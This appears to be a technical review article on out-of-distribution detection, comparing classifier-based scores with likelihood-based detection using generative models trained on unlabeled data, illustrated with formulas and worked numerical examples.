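# Out-of-distribution detection with generative models trained on unlabeled data

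## Unfamiliar inputs, generative models and how detectors are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives the example of a model that predicts how positive movie reviews are. A new movie review is in-distribution, and a sentence unrelated to movies is OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier for food that receives selfies. The classifier labels each selfie as a dish, often with high confidence. A detector lets the system reject the picture or pass it to a person instead.

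Researchers have used the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" since 2017, and most of their detectors start from a classifier and its class labels. Language models and image editors have no such labels. Label-free (or unsupervised) detection fits the detector only on unlabeled in-distribution data. One way to do this is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data, and flag inputs to which the model assigns low probability.

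Zhang and colleagues also formally define a new source as OOD, relative to the training source, if some region of the input space holds nearly all of the new source's probability and almost none of the training source's. This definition is strict. Two newspapers that cover the same events in similar prose would overlap too much to meet it.

### Anomalies, generalization and kinds of shift

Anomaly detection looks for departures from a fixed idea of normal, such as scratched parts on an assembly line. Yang and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection by how each treats the normal data. An anomaly detector treats them as a single group, while an OOD detector usually works beside a classifier that must still tell the classes apart. Without labels, that difference disappears and the two tasks become very similar. They still differ in that an anomaly can be a rare member of the training distribution,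 as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A movie review in rhyming couplets, for example, is unusual but still a movie review. A detector that flags improbable inputs will tend to flag both these rare members and inputs from outside the distribution.

Generalization research also deals with changed inputs, but it aims for models that keep giving correct answers on them. Whether a model should answer or flag the input as unfamiliar depends largely on what has changed. Covariate shift is a change in the style, quality or source of the inputs but not their content, as when photographs of dogs turn blurry. Semantic shift is a change in the content itself, as when a model for cats and dogs receives an airplane. Semantic shift is the main target of OOD detection because most researchers want a model to keep classifying a blurry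 dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as one exception, since a cautious hospital may want the system to refuse any scan that departs from its training data, even if the anatomy is familiar.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. The examples mostly come from a handful of public image datasets:

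- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
- SVHN contains color photographs of house numbers, at the same size.
- MNIST contains grayscale images of handwritten digits.
- Fashion-MNIST contains grayscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

A typical experiment trains a model on one dataset and presents another as OOD. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes, as near-OOD, and MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD. Near and far are relative to the training data. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD for MNIST, with which it shares a background style, and as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. Their rule was that near-OOD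 data show only semantic shift, while far-OOD data also show obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues did not sort by content for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, because its thousand classes are so varied. They instead grouped the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them, and called the harder ones near-OOD.

### What a generative model learns

Unlike a classifier, which learns which label goes with an input, a generative model learns which inputs occur and how often. Raw text or images are therefore enough to train it, and once trained it can usually produce new samples of the same kind.

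Training typically adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training examples. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the data's distribution and the model's:

KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = E[log p_data(x)] − E[log p_model(x)]

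Both averages run over real data. The first term does not depend on the model, so only the second matters in training. The penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for real examples approaches zero. The formula contains no term for inputs outside the training data. The requirement that all probabilities add up to one keeps the probability of those inputs down.

That requirement is also the main computational obstacle, because summing over every possible image is infeasible. The main families of generative model get around it in different ways. An autoregressive model, the type behind most language models, predicts each piece of the input from the pieces before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation between the data and simple random noise, and computes the probability density from how much the transformation stretches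 or squeezes space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples step by step, and gives a bound on the log-likelihood or an approximation of it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated examples from real data, and gives no likelihood.

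Flows, autoregressive models, VAEs and GANs can all generate samples, but a detector also has to compute the likelihood of inputs that the model did not generate. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) treat this as a separate ability in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists. Flows and autoregressive models can compute the likelihood exactly. VAEs give a lower bound, which they warn can be far from the true value. GANs fail because their outputs typically fill only a thin surface within the space of possible images, so almost every real photograph lies off it and has likelihood zero.

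### Likelihood, bits per dimension and perplexity

The likelihood of an input is the probability, or probability density, that a trained model assigns to it. It is a probability for text and a density for images that the model treats as continuous numbers. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one. Raw likelihoods are hard to use because they are products of hundreds or thousands of factors, and a long text has a lower probability than a short one just because it is longer. Researchers therefore take the logarithm and divide the result by the size of the input.

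For images the usual result is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of input values:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

A lower number of bits per dimension means that the model gives an image a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so D is 3,072. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) quotes an average of 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images from an influential earlier experiment. Storing the same images without any model takes 8 bits per value. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to enormous differences in likelihood. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 307 bits over the whole image, which makes one image about 2³⁰⁷ times as likely as the other.

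For text the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Higher perplexity means more surprising text. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) also gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a language model assigns four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. If two unexpected tokens with a probability of 0.01 each replace the last two, the product falls to 1/80,000 and the perplexity rises to about 16.8. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets perplexity as the effective number of equally likely choices at each step,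 which in this example rises from just under three to about seventeen.

Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a few unexpected tokens affect it less in a longer passage. If the same two unexpected tokens appear in a passage of forty, with the other 38 split evenly between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity of the whole passage is only 3.38. A short burst of strange text in a long ordinary document can therefore leave the document's perplexity almost unchanged.

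### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest label-free score is the negative log-likelihood, though it can be misleading. Dauncey and colleagues trace its use for OOD detection to work by Bishop in 1994. Without OOD examples, an engineer has to set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, for instance at the score that 5% of held-out inputs exceed.

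A detector's threshold sets the trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, explain the AUROC as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs the higher scores.

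A detector's AUROC depends as much on the pair of datasets used to test it as on the detector itself. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and found that none performed best on every dataset. When they added covariate-shifted pictures of familiar classes to the in-distribution side of the ImageNet test, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten percentage points, because the detectors tended to flag those pictures too.

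The other common measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Lower is better, and an uninformative detector scores about 95%. Papers differ on which group they call "positive". If OOD inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. If in-distribution inputs are positive, it is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

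The two figures can differ widely. In a test with 100 normal inputs and 100 OOD inputs, suppose 90 of the OOD inputs score above every normal input and the other ten score below every normal input. The AUROC is 0.90. Catching 95 OOD inputs requires a threshold below all the normal scores, so every normal input is flagged and FPR95 is 100%. Accepting 95 normal inputs allows a threshold near the top of the normal scores, so only the ten low-scoring OOD inputs are accepted and FPR95 is 10%.

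Papers differ on whether OOD or in-distribution inputs count as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) observes that papers cite one another while switching between the two conventions without explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, whereas *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and much-used reference point, counts in-distribution inputs as positive. The OpenOOD benchmark switched conventions between its 2022 and 2023 versions. Papers from 2026 still differ, with *OOD-RL-Bench* treating anomalies as positive and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* doing the reverse. Readers therefore need to check both definitions before comparing FPR95 figures. AUROC is unaffected, because swapping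 the groups and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency can decide whether a detector is usable in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of normal inputs, which would be a strong result on many benchmarks. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 49,950, so only about one alarm in 54 is real.

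## What detectors built on classifiers need and what they miss

When a system already has a classifier, the cheapest detector reuses it. A neural classifier first converts an input into features, a vector of internal activations, and then converts the features into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_k)

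Here f_c is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Most detectors of this kind are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from the logits or features of a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Three standard scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of whichever class comes out on top. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging inputs for which it is low:

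MSP(x) = max_c p(c | x)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the top probability is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94.

A classifier can assign a high top probability to an unfamiliar input. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. This probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher values. It worked less well on OOD inputs that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

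The energy score uses the same logits but skips the step that makes them add up to one. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k)

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −log 58.3, or about −4.07. The detector treats inputs with higher energy as less familiar. If every logit rises by six, to 10, 7 and 6, the top probability stays at 0.94 but the energy falls to −10.07. Energy therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned top probabilities of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to an SVHN house number. The energies differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

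Across six OOD datasets, switching from softmax to energy cut the share of OOD images that the detector accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would give a classifier some of the benefits of a generative model, and argue that training pushes energy down on in-distribution data. Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this alignment, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities, and so does not change the training loss.

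The third score, the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, works with features instead of logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the feature vectors of the training examples in each class to get a class mean, μ_c. They also estimate a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features typically vary around those means and is the same for every class. For an input with features h(x), the OOD score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

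M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. If two features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of one unit adds 0.25 to the score for the first and 4 for the second. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Lee and colleagues' basic version detected 55% of SVHN images while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 32% for the maximum softmax probability. Slightly perturbing each input and combining scores from several layers of the network raised the detection rate to 96%.

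All three scores need class labels to train the classifier, but only the Mahalanobis distance needs them again, to compute the class means. None of the three is defined for a model without a fixed set of classes, because there are no class logits to compare or sum and no labeled groups to average.

A language model uses softmax to assign probabilities to possible next tokens. Its top probability after an ordinary prompt like "My favorite city is" may be low because many cities would fit. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests a version of the Mahalanobis distance for models without class labels, which replaces the class means with a single mean for all the data.

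### Failures that a better score cannot fix

Missing labels are a practical obstacle to classifier-based detection, but Li and colleagues object to it even where labels exist. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes its own classes from one another, and its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. Low confidence means that the classifier cannot easily choose among the known classes, and a large feature distance means that the input produced unusual activations, but neither is the same as the input coming from a different source.

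One experiment examined the features of a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network was then given dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence about real trucks.

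These classifiers are deliberately narrow, and a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes has to learn far more distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore estimated how well any detector could do with the features of four ImageNet classifiers. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, sees the features of both in-distribution and OOD examples in advance, and tested it on held-out examples. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did much worse than even this limited oracle.

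Much of the shortfall came from features that were irrelevant to the shift being detected. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD dataset. One dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs of objects outside the thousand classes. For one network, the directions chosen to detect it made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. An engineer therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

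A classifier can be unsure about images from its training distribution and confident about images from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so classifiers trained on ImageNet are less sure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, and the scores did little better than chance on them.

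A detector can also confuse familiar images with OOD images when the classifier gets the familiar ones wrong. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined classifiers trained with some wrong labels. Familiar images that these classifiers misclassified with low confidence had energy scores in the same range as OOD images, even when overall accuracy looked good.

Li and colleagues also measured how common these failures are, using 14 image models and three OOD datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, detectors using the maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The average was also above 60% for energy and two other scores computed from the logits.

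Their text experiment used a version of the language model BART trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set in the same way, the logit-based scores did no better than guessing on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, accepting 95% to 96% of its examples. The paper's detailed results show that they accepted 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, although its main text gives a figure above 92%. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels. The shift is mainly in the source of the sentences, so a model that answers confidently and correctly there is arguably working as intended.

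### More data, ensembles and an extra class

Training the network on more pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks would not help it tell dogs from cats, because nothing in the training would require it to learn the difference.

Ensembles are more promising. An engineer trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection because it should be low within the training data and high outside them.

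Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about which known class to choose, and that it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, a model would become certain of its parameters, and a detector based on this uncertainty would not flag any input as unfamiliar. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that used a probability distribution over the parameters of its last layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a model with a single fixed set of parameters. The argument about unlimited data assumes that in-distribution data determine every parameter. Parameters that don't affect predictions on those data would stay uncertain, so predictions made with different plausible values for them could still disagree on unusual inputs.

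Another option is to add an "other" class and fill it with examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* likewise warns that any classifier trained to separate in-distribution from OOD examples will probably do well on the kinds of OOD data it trained on and fail on others.

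### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also uses examples of unfamiliar inputs, but does not add a class for them. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier to stay uncertain about a large and varied set of outliers, by minimizing

average loss on in-distribution data + λ × average outlier loss

The outlier loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the weight of that loss. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs scraped from the web as outliers and tested the classifier on different kinds of OOD images. At a threshold that caught 95% of those OOD images, training with outliers reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, it reduced the false alarm rate from 42.4% to 4.9% at a threshold that caught 90% of OOD texts.

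The outliers used in training could differ from the inputs the detector would later face, but they had to be realistic. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers learned to detect emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

The method can also work without class labels. For a generative model, Hendrycks and colleagues used a loss that pushes the log-probability of outliers below that of in-distribution examples by a set margin. This is still not strictly label-free detection, because it needs OOD examples. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, synthesizes outliers instead of collecting them, in some cases with a diffusion model.

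Later experiments found limits to how far outlier exposure generalizes. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look little like photographs. The classifier also became more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar classes, because it had learned to assign low confidence to too many images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the technique falls short when anomalies are subtle or normal data are very diverse. For example, random photographs were not very informative as outliers for images of manufactured products. General-purpose language models and image editors usually have diverse normal data.

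### Performance on current benchmarks

Li and colleagues partly accept the main objection to their argument, which is that these scores work reasonably well in practice. They describe the maximum softmax probability as still highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. They also recommend that anyone who uses a classifier for detection pretrain it on many classes, which gives the network more features for recognizing something new. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted 83% of images with a small network trained only on ImageNet, and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on internet-scale image data. The oracle's error with that model was still above 5%, and practical detectors did worse.

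Some of the benefit may come from pretraining on the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, while their ordinary accuracy barely changed. The improvement can be useful in deployment, but it does not show that the detector would do equally well on something absent from pretraining.

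A classifier's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well detectors built on it will work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used the OpenOOD benchmark's software to run 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's level, about 76%, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. The best detector also depended on how the classifier was trained. This undermines what *SABRE* (2026) identifies as a recurring assumption in the field, that a detector that works well on a benchmark will also work well in deployment.

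The hardest recent test comes from ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its thousand classes. One, labeled as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, every combination of model and detector tested accepted at least 51% of the 655. Those using classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels accepted at least 64.4%, even though the comparison included very large pretrained models and recent variants of the Mahalanobis distance.

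For one strong classifier, the best detector's error rate on these images was 3.8 times its rate on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets. Part of the gap may be due to style. Other benchmarks take their OOD images from other sources, which can differ in incidental ways that a detector can exploit, whereas these images were collected the same way as the in-distribution ones. They are also unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for members of ImageNet's classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed or a similar species. Error rates on everyday unfamiliar inputs should therefore be lower.

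## The argument for detecting with a model of the data itself

A classifier-based detector measures how well an input fits the known classes. The alternative is to estimate how probable the input itself is, given the training data. For systems such as language models and image editors, the case for doing so can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Deployed models meet inputs unlike their training data and fail on them without warning.
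2. Many of these models learn without class labels, so classifier-based scores do not apply to them.
3. A generative model can estimate how probable an input is from unlabeled data alone, and the deployed model may itself be such a model.
4. This estimate, or a score derived from it, separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.
5. No other label-free method serves as well.

Conclusion: density-based detection is a practical necessity for such systems.

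The use of density to detect OOD inputs goes back to Bishop (1994). In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) observe that classifier-based detectors do not work for models trained without supervision, and that a generative model that fits its training data well should give OOD inputs a low likelihood. Barkley and colleagues extend the argument to foundation models, which are large pretrained models that serve many tasks. Their detectors score a model's features rather than its likelihood, so their work supports the need for label-free detection more than it supports detecting with a model of the data itself.

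Premises 1 to 4 would show only that density-based detection is useful. To show that it is necessary, the argument also needs premise 5 and an unstated assumption that undetected failures do enough harm to justify a detector. Premise 5 is open to challenge because there are alternatives, such as feature distances and guard models. Premise 4 is doubtful for raw likelihood. Xiao and colleagues tested a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN house numbers, and raw likelihood achieved an AUROC of only 0.16.

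### Bishop's proposal

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wrote that companies hesitated to use neural networks because they could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Novel inputs were an important potential source of errors, so Bishop proposed a numerical measure of novelty and demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

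The method fits a density model to the training inputs and flags any new input whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold. The threshold is one-sided, so the method never flags an input for having an unusually high likelihood. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) report in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Bishop's model learned from four classes and detected data from a fifth. They suspect that this success was a coincidence or depended on the small size of the inputs, which had 16 values each, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

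Smyth proposed a similar approach to fault monitoring in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993), since the training data may not include every kind of fault. He paired a classifier for the known conditions with a density model of the inputs. Both researchers used density to check the inputs of another model. Making up for missing labels became a motive only later.

### What a density threshold assumes

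Bishop treated detection as a choice between two sources, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, explain. If the densities of both sources are known, the best OOD score is their ratio:

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

This follows from the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma. Thresholding this ratio catches the most OOD inputs of any detector with the same false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

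Because p_out is unknown, Bishop replaced it with a constant, which assumes that OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. The ratio is then a constant divided by p_in(x), so ranking inputs from highest to lowest ratio ranks them from least to most probable under the in-distribution model. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses this to show that a density threshold achieves the best possible AUROC against uniform OOD data.

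Suppose that each input is a single number, that in-distribution inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and that OOD inputs are uniform between −5 and 5, with a density of 0.1. At x = 0, the in-distribution density is about 0.4, so the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density is 0.25. At x = 4, the in-distribution density is about 0.00013 and the ratio is nearly 750. If one input in a hundred is OOD, then by Bayes' rule the probability that an input is OOD is about 0.25% at x = 0 and 88% at x = 4.

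The same threshold fails if OOD inputs cluster near zero, which is Zhang and Wischik's counterexample. If these inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is highest at x = 0, where the density threshold is least likely to flag an input. The density score then has an AUROC of about 0.06, even though the model of the in-distribution data is perfect.

For images, a uniform alternative means choosing every pixel value at random, which almost always produces something that looks like colored static. A threshold on pixel density is therefore the ideal way to tell photographs from static. It is not guaranteed to be ideal for detecting house numbers or selfies, because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

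For text, the uniform alternative is a random string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage is more probable under this alternative than under the language model only if its perplexity exceeds 50,000. Coherent text on an unfamiliar subject would normally have a perplexity far below that. Detecting it requires a much lower threshold, and the theory does not guarantee that likelihood ranks such text correctly.

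Distance-based detectors usually make the same assumption, as *FLatS* (2023) points out. The log-density of a normal distribution fitted to the features is −½ times the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. The label-free version that Barkley and colleagues test can therefore count as a density threshold too. This method is an example of the approach the argument supports if "density-based" is read broadly, but a rival to it if the term is read narrowly.

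Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues show that stretching one part of the space more than another can reverse which of two points has the higher density. OOD inputs could thus be far from uniform in pixel space but closer to uniform in a network's features. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes them uniform. Even if such a transformation exists, finding it seems to require knowing where the OOD inputs are.

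It is hard to detect OOD inputs without assuming something about them. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly from in-distribution data alone. Bishop's choice is also an assumption, though a reasonable default for an engineer who knows nothing about what inputs will arrive.

### How each kind of model computes a likelihood

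An autoregressive model's likelihood follows the chain rule of probability:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Suppose a language model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "film" 0.02 after "The", and "drags" 0.001 after "The film". Multiplying these gives the three words together a probability of one in a million. Image models can do the same with color values, predicting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture from those before it. The calculation takes little compute for a language model, because a single pass over a finished text gives the probability of every token.

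For a normalizing flow that turns random noise z, with density p_Z, into a data point x, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, give the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − log |det J(z)|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much the transformation expands volume near z. A simple example is x = 2z, where z is a single number from a standard normal distribution. The transformation spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density at x is half the density at z. The density is 0.242 at z = 1 and 0.121 at the corresponding point, x = 2. If a flow doubled all 3,072 values of an image, the density would fall by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or one bit per dimension. Flow designers choose transformations whose determinants are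 easy to compute.

A VAE generates an input from a short code z. Its exact likelihood is an average over every possible code, which is too expensive to compute. Xiao and colleagues give the standard lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The encoder outputs q(z | x), a distribution over codes z that could have produced x. The first term measures how well those codes reconstruct x, and the second is a penalty that grows as q(z | x) departs from the model's prior distribution over codes.

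The bound can be checked by hand when there are only two possible codes, A and B. Suppose both are equally likely in advance, and that A produces the input with probability 0.08 and B with probability 0.02. The true likelihood is the average, 0.05. If the encoder gives A a probability of 0.8, the correct value by Bayes' rule, the bound equals the true likelihood. If it gives each code 0.5, the bound corresponds to a likelihood of only 0.04. A VAE can therefore underestimate the likelihood of an unfamiliar input just because its encoder estimates the code probabilities poorly for that input. Xiao and colleagues use a refined bound that draws several codes and averages their weighted probabilities, which reduces the error but takes more computation.

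Diffusion models offer two ways to compute a likelihood. The first treats the increasingly noisy versions of an input as a long series of codes, and gives a bound much like the VAE's. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) write this bound as a reconstruction term minus one KL penalty for each denoising step. Each penalty depends on how well the network predicts the noise at that step. The calculation can be slow. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, scoring an image this way took 1,000 passes through the network, compared with one for the label-free Mahalanobis distance.

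The second route uses the probability-flow equation, which replaces the random noising process with a smooth path that has the same distribution at every noise level:

dz/dt = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² s(z, t)

The functions f and g describe the noising process, and s is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which the network has learned to estimate. Following the path from a data point at time 0 to pure noise at time T works like a normalizing flow with infinitely many small steps. If v stands for the right-hand side of the equation, the log-likelihood is

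log p(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫ ∇·v dt

The divergence ∇·v measures how quickly the path expands or contracts the space around the point. In the earlier example, where x = 2z, going from data to noise halves every number. A path that does this steadily over one unit of time has v = −z ln 2 and a divergence of −ln 2. The formula therefore subtracts ln 2 from the log-density, which halves the density, as before.

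Järve and colleagues call the resulting likelihood exact, up to numerical accuracy. They compute it by following the path in 50 steps and estimating the divergence from random samples. "Exact" refers to the likelihood under the trained model, so the calculation doesn't correct any error in what the model has learned. The same is true of the exact likelihoods of flows and autoregressive models.

### Unfamiliar inputs and silent failure

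The first premise is easy to accept in the weak form that any widely used system will sometimes receive inputs unlike its training data, and that some of its answers will be confidently wrong. Morningstar et al. and Kamkari et al. make this point using self-driving cars and medicine as examples, but neither paper measures how often it happens in deployment.

The classifier experiments described earlier show that failures can be silent, but they provide less evidence about how often unfamiliar inputs cause failures. A model trained on a broad range of data may handle many new inputs correctly, and flagging those would only add false alarms. Bishop studied the relationship between the novelty of an input and the reliability of the network's output. The argument depends on this relationship being strong, because detecting novelty is useful for safety only to the extent that novelty predicts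 error.

### Captions, instructions and ratings as labels

Barkley and colleagues give two practical reasons for working without labels. Class labels are often unavailable, especially for language models that learn from large unlabeled collections and then receive open-ended inputs. Fine-tuning a model to improve detection also requires maintaining a separate version for each task. Morningstar and colleagues add that training a network to predict labels can discard information useful for detection, though they concede it can also highlight such information.

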